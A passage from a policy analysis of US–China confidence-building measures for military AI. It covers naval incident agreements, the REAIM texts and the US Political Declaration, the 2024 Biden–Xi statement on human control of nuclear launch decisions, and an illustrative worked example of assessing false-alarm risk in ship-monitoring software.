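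The agreement does not limit either side's fleet or weapons, and it sets no minimum distances. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed figures, US negotiators preferred general rules of conduct, and the dispute was still open 45 years later, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. What counts as "well clear" is therefore partly a matter of opinion. In February 2017 a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the destroyer USS *Porter* in the Black Sea, at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. The two navies held their review that July and met again in Moscow a year later, as the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) confirms. By then the meetings gave them a place to complain about such behaviour but did not reliably stop it.

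### The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998

The United States and China signed a much more limited agreement on 19 January 1998. Its full text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998), sets up meetings but contains no rules for ships or aircraft. Delegations led by an admiral or a general meet each year for two or three days, hosted by each country in turn. Working groups of specialists study particular subjects, and either side can propose a special meeting after an incident. Both sides must agree on the agenda. They keep the details of their discussions confidential and may release only an agreed summary.

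Three years later, a Chinese fighter collided with a US EP-3 surveillance plane about seventy miles off Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged US plane landed on the island, and China held its crew for eleven days. In 2009, five Chinese vessels surrounded the US surveillance ship *Impeccable* in the South China Sea. Two of them tried to snag its towed sonar cable, then stopped in front of the ship and forced it to make an emergency stop. The two countries met under the agreement after both incidents, including at a special session in Guam in September 2001 and another in August 2009.

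Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, a study for the US National Defense University, argue that existing international rules should have been enough to prevent the incidents and that China sometimes chose not to follow them. The encounters took place in China's exclusive economic zone, which usually extends 200 nautical miles from a country's coast and gives that country special rights over marine resources. Most governments treat these waters as open to foreign navies, but China regards military surveillance there as illegal and hostile. *Maritime Confrontation Highlights Troubled State of China-U.S. Defense Diplomacy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused the *Impeccable* of breaking both international and Chinese law. According to Redden and Saunders, Chinese crews harassed US ships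 deliberately to make surveillance harder and riskier.

Later events support this explanation. In 2014 the two countries agreed on rules of behaviour, first for encounters at sea and then in the air. But the US continued to complain about unsafe Chinese manoeuvres, according to The Diplomat's *US and China Conclude Annual Military Safety Talks in Hawaii* (2017). In May 2017, for example, two Chinese jets intercepted a US radiation-detecting aircraft at high speed.

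Redden and Saunders list three conditions that made the Soviet agreement possible. Both superpowers feared that an incident could escalate, both spied on each other in similar ways, and their relations were improving. In 2012 they found these conditions too weak between the United States and China, though they thought that could change as China's navy grew and operated farther from home.

Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain who worked at the Pentagon during the negotiations of the 1990s, opposed copying the Soviet agreement for another reason. Between 2005 and 2009, most of the interference came from Chinese law-enforcement and fisheries agencies, which an agreement between navies would not bind. Pedrozo also objected that such an agreement would raise the prestige of China's navy, but this has little to do with safety. The point about other agencies is stronger and also applies to AI, because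 rules for naval drones would not cover drones operated by a coast guard or private contractor unless the text included them.

### The measures proposed for AI

In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney argued that Cold War confidence-building measures could serve as a model for managing the risks of military AI. The CNAS study by Horowitz and Scharre then examined specific measures and the drawbacks of each. They presented these as ideas for discussion, without advocating any of them.

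The most ambitious was an "international autonomous incidents agreement". If an uncrewed patrol boat turned sharply towards a foreign frigate near a disputed reef, for example, the frigate's captain would not know whether an officer or the software had ordered the turn, and might mistake a programming quirk for a threat. Under an incidents agreement, both countries would program their boats to keep away from crewed ships and would have a military channel for asking about odd behaviour. Although outsiders cannot inspect a drone's code, they could notice violations by watching how it behaves. A country could also begin alone by declaring that its drones will fire only if fired at, and if every navy did the same, no drone would fire first.

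Such an agreement could fail because one side gains by breaking it. CNAS gives the example of submarines in the First World War. Navies abandoned the old rules for stopping merchant ships because the rules required submarines to surface, where they were easy to sink. The agreement could also fail by accident. If the patrol boat malfunctions and charges the frigate, the captain has more reason to assume hostile intent, because both navies have promised that their boats will not do this. Programmers would also need a distance in metres for "well clear", which would reopen the two navies' unsettled argument about fixed distances.

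The idea attracted interest in both countries. In February 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's armed forces, cited the 1972 agreement in calling for US–Chinese confidence-building measures that would extend to military AI. But few people had worked on the details. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether an incidents agreement was feasible, and a resulting workshop. One participant thought the attendees had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems than everyone combined had spent before.

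A second measure was to mark autonomous vehicles with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal, so that observers would not mistake a machine's action for a commander's deliberate message. The frigate's captain, seeing a light that means "no human operator", might wait before reading the boat's turn as a threat. But a navy could switch on the light for a boat under remote control and blame the software for an intended provocation. As a Lawfare article on AI points out, lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of what its user planned. Honest markings can also mislead, because many vehicles switch between modes during a mission. Even their own operators have sometimes misunderstood which functions were automatic, and accidents resulted. The lights could indicate a vehicle's level on the five-level scale that the Chinese experts proposed at the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, but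 only if the vehicle stayed at one level.

Advance notice is the simplest measure to copy from the 1972 agreement, which provides for warnings three to five days ahead. CNAS included a version in the incidents agreement, under which states would share information about plans to deploy autonomous systems in disputed areas. Notice of tests would serve the same purpose. A government that sees fifty drones take off together near its coast could mistake a trial for the start of an attack, and a few days' notice makes that less likely. But the other side could also use the notice to decide when to send its surveillance ships, which gives a navy a reason to disclose as little as possible. Much AI testing also takes place on computers, where a rival can't see it and so can't misread it. A notice might cover the drones' flight but not the software update that changed how they choose targets.

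Other proposals concerned testing. States could publish how they test military AI, without revealing what the systems can do, and could agree on common standards for good testing. In peacetime, an army that mistakenly believes its rival is fielding AI without proper tests may cut its own tests short to keep up, and the rival may then do the same. CNAS calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety. Evidence that the rival tests its systems properly would reduce the pressure to rush.

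No one could enforce or verify these standards, so a government could publish a strict procedure and not follow it. If the exchange did improve testing, it would also make a rival's weapons more reliable, and a state would have to decide whether it is safer facing an opponent whose AI works or one whose AI has accidents. CNAS leaves this question open, and the answer probably depends on the system. Accurate targeting software makes an enemy more dangerous in war, but an early-warning system that raises false alarms is dangerous at any time. This suggests starting the exchange with warning systems, though governments guard these closely.

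The last proposal was for nuclear-armed states to agree that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons. It would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack has killed the country's leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automatic one, called Perimeter. If a human makes the decision, a false alarm can start a war only if that person believes it. But a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. CNAS also acknowledges a strategic argument for such a system, which is that leaders who can count on automatic retaliation have less reason to launch in a hurry when a warning is ambiguous.

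Cheating on an agreement to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control would do the other parties relatively little harm, since most of them would be promising only what they already intended to do. This makes the agreement easier to accept than most confidence-building measures, but it also means that signing would change little. The agreement also wouldn't cover AI that advises the person making the decision, where automation bias could do much of the damage. The idea still made progress among the experts, and Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists agreement on the importance of human control over nuclear decisions among the results of the dialogue with Tsinghua.

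### China's position paper of December 2021

China's government wrote a position paper for the CCW's review conference in December 2021 that covered military uses of AI in general, not only autonomous weapons. The paper called on states, especially the major powers, to develop military AI prudently, not to seek absolute military advantage through it, and to avoid miscalculation and escalation. It also called on them to manage uses of AI by tier and category, to keep immature technology out of service where it could do serious harm, and to work towards broadly accepted international rules.

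The 2021 paper recommended that weapon systems remain under human control and that people be able to halt them at any time. This was stricter than the ban China proposed in 2018, which could have allowed a drone that nobody can recall. The paper's recommendations were not binding on anyone, including China.

Some of the paper's wording closely resembles Fu's essay of a year earlier, notably the demand to guarantee the security of AI data and restrict its military use. Ideas from the dialogue may have reached the ministry, but it is at least as likely that Fu, a former vice minister, was expressing views that officials already held. The paper did not include practical measures like those in the Track 2 and CNAS proposals, such as a procedure for encounters between drones, notices of tests or a hotline.

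### Channels that close in a crisis

On 5 August 2022, China cancelled the next meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement, along with defence policy talks and a planned conversation between regional commanders. Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan that week, and Chinese forces were holding live-fire exercises around the island. The maritime meetings, last held in December 2021, did not resume until April 2024, according to Clark's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*.

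The main objection to confidence-building measures between rivals is that they seem to work while relations are tolerable and to disappear when ships and aircraft are closest to a clash. CNAS itself concedes that military dialogues are hardest when they are most needed. Talks had also been interrupted before 2022. China postponed several high-level defence talks in late 2008 over US arms sales to Taiwan, Inside Defense reported. The maritime session planned for December 2020 collapsed when the United States accused the Chinese side of failing to attend, while China said the Americans had tried to force the agenda, according to Ng's *US and China maritime defence talks to resume after blame game*.

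The US and Soviet navies held their 1980 annual review of the Incidents at Sea Agreement despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April, four months after the invasion, the US Navy counted eight violations of the agreement around one of its ships, the USS *Harlan County*, in the Barents Sea. Senior officers in Washington considered postponing the review, which was due in Moscow on 12 May. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against this because the Soviet side might claim that the United States had breached the agreement and insist on renegotiating it. He also argued that the review was the proper place to complain about the violations. The delegation went to Moscow but turned down the more lavish entertainment. Winkler writes that their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

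A channel can survive a crisis, but this case shows that both sides must value it. Both navies expected to gain from the meeting, and officials in Washington thought cancelling it would hurt their own side. In 2022 Beijing cancelled talks to punish Washington, which makes sense only if it believed that the United States needed them more. Ten years earlier, Redden and Saunders had observed that Chinese leaders and officers tended to see the risk of escalation at sea as limited and manageable. A government that believes this loses little by closing a channel. Better procedures in the agreement would not change that calculation, though a frightening incident might.

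The design of a measure still matters because some parts can work without meetings. A captain can keep a safe distance, and a navy can broadcast a warning, even when the diplomats are not speaking. The 1998 agreement consisted entirely of meetings, so cancelling them left nothing in operation. The 2014 rules of behaviour could apply without meetings, although the two militaries lost their regular occasion to review them. For AI, this favours rules that engineers can build into a drone in advance, rather than arrangements that require an official to answer the telephone during a crisis.

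## 2023 and 2024: voluntary declarations and the US–China statement on nuclear weapons

In February 2023, the US and Chinese governments both took part in the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, although their militaries had still not resumed the maritime safety meetings that China had cancelled over Taiwan. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the summit, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended, according to the Dutch government's *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). Governments decided individually whether to endorse the closing text, so a single objection could not block it, unlike under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

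By the end of 2024, governments had produced three voluntary texts on military AI, and the presidents of the United States and China had agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons.

### Three texts, and China's position on each

Fifty-seven states supported the Hague summit's Call to Action, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, according to GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023). Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* put the number at more than 60. China endorsed the text but recommended working through the United Nations. Endorsing it committed states to little, as many of its 25 points begin with phrases such as "we recognise" or "we invite" (REAIM, 2023). Human rights experts and academics objected that it was not binding and did not address concerns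 such as AI-guided drones.

At the same summit, the United States presented its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. It released a revised version in November 2023, with ten measures (A to J). By 1 November, 32 states had endorsed it, according to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Later that month the total was 47, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, published by the Pentagon's news service.

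China did not join the endorsing states. It preferred the UN, and it also had reason to distrust a US-founded group whose members promise to keep talking among themselves and may add further measures they find appropriate. In its own AI proposal, published in October 2023, China opposed "forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back.

The second REAIM summit took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. Officials from 96 countries attended and 61 countries endorsed its Blueprint for Action, according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), which cites South Korea's foreign ministry. China attended but did not endorse the blueprint. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reports that the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

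China's government does not appear to have publicly explained its refusal. Its preference for the UN cannot be the whole reason, because the Hague summit was also outside the UN. The Blueprint's most important addition since The Hague was a clause calling it crucial to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" (REAIM, 2024). China had already declined to make a commitment on AI and nuclear weapons, according to GZERO's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Two months after Seoul, China accepted a much narrower sentence on the same subject, so it may have refused to endorse the Blueprint because the clause was too broad.

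| | Call to Action (The Hague, February 2023) | Political Declaration (November 2023 version) | Blueprint for Action (Seoul, September 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing states | 57 by GCSP's count | 47 in November 2023 | 61 |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Human responsibility | States "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible for decisions | Use within a responsible human chain of command; senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | Responsibility can never pass to machines; humans stay appropriately involved, including in the use of force |
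| Testing | A warning that using AI without enough testing may cause harm | Rigorous testing for defined uses, over a system's whole life | A commitment to further discussion, including on testing protocols |
| Legal review | No provision | States should take steps "such as legal reviews" | Encouragement to develop review procedures |
| Risk assessment | Recognition of the need to assess risks for each type of use and context | "Careful consideration of risks and benefits"; safeguards against failures | Recognition that states need to identify, assess and address risks; encouragement of measures to reduce them |
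| Nuclear weapons | No provision | No provision | Human control and involvement, including in actions that inform a decision |

The Declaration is the most specific of the three about engineering. Suppose an army buys software that picks out military trucks in drone video. Under measure H, the army should define precisely what the software is for, such as finding trucks in open desert by day. Under measure I, it should test the software for that use and keep testing it as the software changes. Operators should learn the software's limits so that they don't accept whatever it marks (G), and should be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways (J). If the army later wants to use the software in a city, that falls outside the defined use and requires new tests. Following these steps would probably prevent many of the failures that come from using a system in conditions its designers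 never tested.

The Declaration does not set an error rate above which an army should stop using the software. Measure F calls for documentation that "relevant defense personnel" can audit, which means the army's own staff. Endorsing states also promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, and each state decides what is appropriate.

On legal review, the Declaration is weaker but broader than the guiding principles that the CCW's parties endorsed in 2019. Those principles stated that governments "must" determine whether a new weapon would be lawful, whereas measure B uses "should". But the Declaration covers any military use of AI, including software that only makes recommendations, while the 2019 principle applied to weapons.

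Lee reports in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* that government representatives called the Seoul Blueprint more "action-oriented" than the text from The Hague. RSIS (2025) singled out the Blueprint's points on nuclear weapons, legal review and data governance as potentially important for future norms, which is a fair description. But the Blueprint is weaker than the Declaration on testing, because endorsing states agree only to discuss test procedures. Under Point 12, work on responsible AI should not hamper AI research and innovation.

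The text with the fewest obligations refers explicitly to risk assessment. In The Hague, states recognised the need to assess the risks of different AI techniques in different uses and military contexts. These distinctions are sensible because the same image-recognition program carries little risk when it sorts spare parts and a great deal when it selects targets. But no state undertook to carry out an assessment or share one with another state.

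### China's Global AI Governance Initiative

On 18 October 2023, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. China's UN ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General five days later. *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Foreign Ministry, is mostly about civilian AI. It contains one sentence on military AI, in which China asks all countries, especially major ones, to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to the technology.

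This was less than China had asked for in its 2021 position paper, which called for tiered management of military uses. The Initiative proposes risk-based testing, tiered management, risk assessments and the exchange of good practice for AI in general, but does not mention how armed forces would apply them. It also calls for AI to remain under human control at all times.

China also used the Initiative to criticize US restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, opposing "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. It demanded equal rights for all countries to develop AI and supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern it.

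At a press conference on 30 November 2023, China's defence ministry spokesman, Wu Qian, repeated the call for major powers to be "prudent and responsible" in the military use of AI (Jiang, 2023, *China's Defense Ministry calls for 'prudent and responsible' approach to AI*). A year later, a White House account of a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents used the same words.

### From Woodside to Lima

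Official US–China talks on AI began with a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Semafor's *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation* reported that the presidents agreed to restore military communications and to start expert discussions on the risks of AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the White House announced government talks on the risks of "advanced AI systems", while the Chinese statement was vaguer.

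In April 2024, shortly before the first session, Tsinghua University scholars Xiao and Zhu (2024) predicted in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the session would probably avoid military AI. They argued that governance of civilian AI was an easier subject for governments with so little trust in each other. They thought unofficial experts should continue to discuss the military side.

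The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the US side, which also included the Commerce Department. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists these participants and names no defence ministry on either side.

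The talks went badly. The Americans raised China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese delegation protested against US "restrictions and pressure", according to AP's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024). Four people who attended later told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed US concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see a trap in any US proposal to limit a technology.

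They had some grounds for this. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) begins its recommendations to Washington with "bold action" to constrain China's progress in military AI, and later advises negotiating with China to reduce the risks of the same technology. Both policies are defensible as ways to avoid a war on bad terms, but a Chinese official who read the list would reasonably ask whether the second was a means to the first.

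On 17 July 2024, China suspended its separate talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation, citing US arms sales to Taiwan. The talks had resumed only the previous November, after a gap of several years. RSIS (2024) had warned in May that a dialogue on AI could not be kept fully separate from the rest of the US–China relationship. The suspension left the two countries without regular official talks on nuclear arms, and they had not held a second round of talks on AI.

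Biden and Xi nevertheless reached an understanding on both subjects when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, about two months before Biden left office. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it in "a prudent and responsible manner". China had never made such a statement about nuclear weapons before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

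The presidents did not sign a document, and each government published its own, slightly different account. The main Chinese account, the Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the sentence on nuclear weapons but omits the one on military AI. A second account, which the ministry's spokesperson issued about four hours later, includes both. The omission may mean little, since the phrase was China's own, but the two governments clearly treated the nuclear sentence as the more important result.

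### What the Lima statement covers

The statement clearly rules out letting a machine decide by itself to use a nuclear weapon. A "dead hand" automatic retaliation system would contradict it if the system could launch without anyone's approval. The statement leaves open nearly all uses of AI in the steps before that decision.

A president could order a nuclear strike because of a false alarm and still meet the statement's requirement that a human control the decision. For example, a satellite might detect heat from a fire, and a program might classify it as a missile launch. Working from that mistake, other programs would estimate where and when the missile would land, compare possible responses, and rank one first, with targets already chosen. An officer would summarise all this for the president, who might have only minutes to decide.

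The statement therefore leaves open three uses of AI that could largely determine a leader's choice:

- **Early warning.** Software may judge whether an attack is under way. Neither side promised to have people check its output or to compare it with a second kind of sensor, such as radar.
- **Targeting.** Software may locate a rival's missile launchers and match weapons to them. If a state fears that AI has made its launchers easy to find, it has a reason to use them early in a crisis.
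- **Advice to leaders.** Software may summarise intelligence, predict how the enemy will react and recommend a response. Automation bias is most dangerous here, because a leader has little time to question the recommendation.

The Seoul clause went further because states that endorsed the Blueprint agreed to keep humans involved in actions that inform a decision, which include early warning and advice. "Involvement" is a loose term that an officer glancing at a screen could satisfy. Still, a critic could cite the Seoul wording, but not the Lima wording, when asking a government who checks its warning software. The Los Angeles Times described the Lima accord as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but that would cover communications, warning and planning as well as the decision, and neither president promised to keep AI out of all of these.

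*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) argues that using AI in military capabilities and decision-making creates risks even if neither country gives machines control of its nuclear weapons. A recent non-nuclear incident supports this. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US military analyst used a language model to prepare an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, but the US military made plans to intercept the ship, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The error happened under direct human supervision, as *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) stresses, so a rule reserving the final decision for a person would not have prevented it.

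The word "control" also has no agreed meaning. The statement does not specify which human must decide, how much time that person needs or what information must come from a source other than AI. It does not mention inspections, information exchange or a follow-up meeting.

### Why nuclear weapons and not conventional ones

Neither country had to change its plans. Sullivan said the agreement did not come from a fear that either was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons, according to The Edge Singapore. He called human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start. A Biden administration national security memorandum from October 2024 had already forbidden using AI to bypass existing launch procedures, according to GZERO's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University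 of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm launching a weapon.

It probably also helped that a promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons applies equally to both countries, whatever the size of their arsenals. In early 2024, the United States had an estimated 3,708 warheads in its stockpile and China about 500, according to *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* figures cited by RSIS. Limits on warhead numbers could keep China's arsenal smaller than the American one or require the United States to accept China's expansion. This difference may explain how China could suspend arms control talks in July and still accept the Lima sentence in November.

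Leaders also have their own reasons to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions. A president or party leader who lets software decide whether to launch gives up personal power as well as safety. Nuclear weapons are few, and governments already control them through a small number of people, so human approval adds little delay given the gravity of a launch.

Most of this is reversed for conventional weapons. Armies are buying AI because it works faster than people, and requiring a human check on every drone or incoming missile could remove that advantage. Thousands of soldiers would have to apply the rule, often with poor communications. If only one side followed it in a battle, that side could lose. A government that secretly automated its nuclear launches would gain much less, and its own false alarms would put it in danger.

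Defining autonomy is a further obstacle. To agree that humans decide on nuclear use, officials only need to identify that decision, but for conventional weapons they would have to settle which functions a machine may perform, the question that had divided delegations in Geneva since 2014. According to Xiao and Zhu, unofficial experts from Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution worked on terms for years and agreed on 25, but still differed over the line between autonomy and intelligence. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* predicted that an agreement on nuclear weapons would be far easier to reach than one on other autonomous weapons, but warned that a formal version would still have to define autonomy.

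The sentence still has some value, because China had resisted saying it in public and both governments can now quote it to each other. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal". In November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would cover far more than the Lima statement, but neither side has explained how it would work.

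### The case for voluntary texts, and the case against

The most obvious advantage of a voluntary text is that states can agree on it quickly. The endorsing states adopted the Call to Action at the end of a two-day summit, and no parliament had to ratify it. The United States published its Declaration, revised it and gathered 47 endorsements within ten months. By then, the CCW's parties had discussed autonomous weapons for nine years without starting to negotiate a treaty. Detailed treaty language is also risky when technology changes quickly, whereas governments can revise a voluntary text whenever they meet.

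States moved this quickly largely because the new texts required little of them. The CCW's eleven guiding principles of 2019 already covered human responsibility, legal review and risk assessment, and Russia had accepted them. The Call to Action has no provision for legal review. The main gain from the new texts was broader scope, since they apply to intelligence analysis, planning software and logistics as well as weapons.

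Voluntary texts also give governments a common vocabulary. The phrase "prudent and responsible" passed from a Chinese proposal into a US presidential statement. The United States included a clause on human control over nuclear decisions in the first version of its Declaration in February 2023 and dropped it from the second, but nearly the same words returned in the Seoul Blueprint. The third REAIM summit, in A Coruña in 2026, built on the texts from the first two summits. Shared words can conceal disagreement, as "autonomous weapon" has done for years, but officials who have already agreed on a phrase can at least start their next meeting by discussing what it means.

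The most ambitious claim is that voluntary practice may become law. One way is for states to turn a declaration into a treaty once they have found it acceptable in practice. In October 1963, the UN General Assembly called on states not to place nuclear weapons in orbit, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both said that they did not intend to. The Outer Space Treaty made this binding in 1967. The case resembles the Lima statement in that both powers gave up something they did not plan to do. It differs in that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the treaty by 1967.

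The other route to binding rules is customary international law, which does not require a treaty. A customary rule arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. If most armies tested AI as the Declaration describes, the practice would exist. The belief would be harder to show, because endorsing a text as non-binding is evidence that a government does not regard it as law. A few summits cannot outweigh that evidence, though consistent practice over many years could.

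However, nobody checks whether endorsing states do what they promised. If an army skips the tests in measure I to get a drone to the front sooner, other governments will probably never know. Even if the army published its test results, they could not tell whether it had complied, because the Declaration contains no standard for passing a test.

Rivals most need to reassure one another, because the danger of inadvertent escalation is greatest between them, but Russia endorsed none of the three texts and China endorsed only the weakest. If Canada promises the United States to train its drone operators well, the training may improve, but the two countries were already unlikely to go to war with each other by mistake. Supporters can answer that willing states may set a standard that others later adopt, as happened with some arms treaties. That works better when outsiders want to join the group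 than when they suspect it exists to contain them.

A government can also leave a voluntary text without penalty, and often without announcing it. China did not withdraw from the Call to Action when it declined to endorse the Blueprint. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the AI dialogue with China, but that it was not particularly interested at first. The administration did not arrange another meeting, which broke no obligation and required no formal renunciation.

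Voluntary texts can also take the place of stronger ones, as Palestine's delegation had warned in Geneva. Some evidence suggests this was part of their purpose. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) described the US push for voluntary norms as an attempt to fend off calls for a binding ban on "killer robots". A treaty might have failed even without the voluntary texts, since Russia had blocked progress in Geneva before the first REAIM summit.

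States are more likely to keep a voluntary promise when doing so doesn't put them at a military disadvantage. An army benefits from testing its targeting software even if its rivals don't test theirs, because a faulty drone may mistake its own side's trucks for the enemy's. A shared declaration can spread good testing methods to armies that would otherwise learn them through accidents. But requiring human approval for every strike can put an army at a disadvantage. If an enemy jams the radio link between drones and their operators, an army that requires approval must call off its attack, while one that lets the software decide can continue. Its commanders would need more than an unenforced declaration to believe that the other side was also requiring approval.

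## How military AI risk assessment works and how it entered the talks

The voluntary texts of 2023 and 2024 all refer to the risks of military AI, but none explains how an army should assess them. Some defence ministries have their own procedures. Every British defence team that develops or uses AI must carry out an ethical risk assessment, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024). The U.S. Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) sets rules for testing and approving autonomous weapons. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, include reliability and the ability to deactivate a system that does not behave as intended, but leave the method to the allies.

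A full assessment has eight steps. Assessors define the system and its use, list the ways it could fail, estimate how likely and how harmful each failure is, and assign a risk tier. They then choose safeguards, test the system, monitor it in service and reassess it when something changes.

A case that Chinese and European experts discussed in unofficial talks shows what the steps involve. In it, software that helps a navy monitor ships misidentifies a civilian vessel as hostile. Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) describes the case without figures, so the numbers for it below are illustrative.

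### Defining the system and listing its failures

Assessors begin by describing in writing what the system does, where it will operate and who acts on its output. Suppose a navy wants software to monitor a busy strait. The software combines radar, camera images and the identification signals merchant ships broadcast, and it flags ships that may be hostile. An officer reviews each alarm and decides what to do. The written description should also exclude uses the navy has not planned for, such as guarding a crowded harbour, where the kinds of ships would be different.

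The definition of a weapon system affects which rules apply. The Pentagon's directive does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so software that only flags ships for an officer may fall outside it, even if the officer then orders a missile strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the US think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would require a new definition. The British requirement avoids this gap because it applies to every team that uses AI.

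The assessors then list possible failures. The training images might include too few of the wooden fishing boats common in the strait. A smuggler might broadcast a false identity, or an officer might trust the software too much. A neighbouring state might see the interception of one of its boats as harassment.

For their maritime case, the Chinese and European experts listed gaps in training data, bias, the difficulties of automated decisions, and the lack of standard procedures for agencies and countries to contact each other after an incident. Testing the software would not reveal the lack of procedures, which could determine whether a mistake leads to a crisis.

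### Estimating likelihood and harm

Suppose 1,000 vessels pass through the strait in a week and 2 of them are hostile. The software detects 95% of hostile ships and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The expected number of alarms is then:

- real alarms: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
- false alarms: 998 × 0.02 ≈ 20
- all alarms: about 22, of which 1.9 ÷ 21.9, or about 9%, are real

Most alarms are false because so few of the ships are hostile. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise the software as 98% accurate, since it classifies about 980 of the 1,000 ships correctly. But software that never raised an alarm would be 99.8% accurate. A navy that asks only for "accuracy" therefore learns very little about the risk.

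The officers who review the alarms are part of the system too. Suppose they recognise 90% of false alarms when they have enough time, but only 60% in a crisis, when they are rushed. For simplicity, assume they never dismiss a real alarm.

| Per 1,000 vessels (illustrative) | Careful review | Hasty review |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms from the software | 20 | 20 |
| False alarms that reviewers catch | 18 | 12 |
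| False alarms that remain | 2 | 8 |
| Real alarms | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Chance that a ship the reviewers confirm as hostile really is | About 1 in 2 | About 1 in 5 |

The software performs equally well in both columns, but officers wrongly confirm four times as many civilian ships as hostile when they hurry. Experiments on automation bias can help show how much people's performance actually drops. An assessment that assumes the figure for calm conditions would understate the danger in a crisis, when misidentifying a ship could do the most damage.

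The estimate combines the likelihood of a mistake with the harm it would do. If the officer responds to an alarm by calling the ship on the radio, a mistake wastes a few minutes. An armed interception could injure a fishing crew and bring a protest from their government, and a missile could sink a ferry. The harm depends mainly on what the navy does with the alarm, which the software's developer may not know.

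### Setting a tier and choosing safeguards

Tiers let an organisation spend the most effort on the most dangerous uses. The British toolkit, developed by the ministry's research laboratory Dstl, begins with a quick triage and then uses a risk's impact and likelihood to determine how senior the person who accepts it must be. In the United States, a framework that accompanied the Biden administration's October 2024 memorandum separated prohibited uses from "high-impact" ones that needed extra safeguards. Trump rescinded and replaced that memorandum in June 2026 and told the military to adopt AI faster, as Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes.

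States have not agreed on a common scale of risk tiers. The table below uses a simple invented scale for the strait, and the same software falls into a different tier for each use.

| What follows a confirmed alarm | Possible harm from a mistake | Tier | Safeguards |
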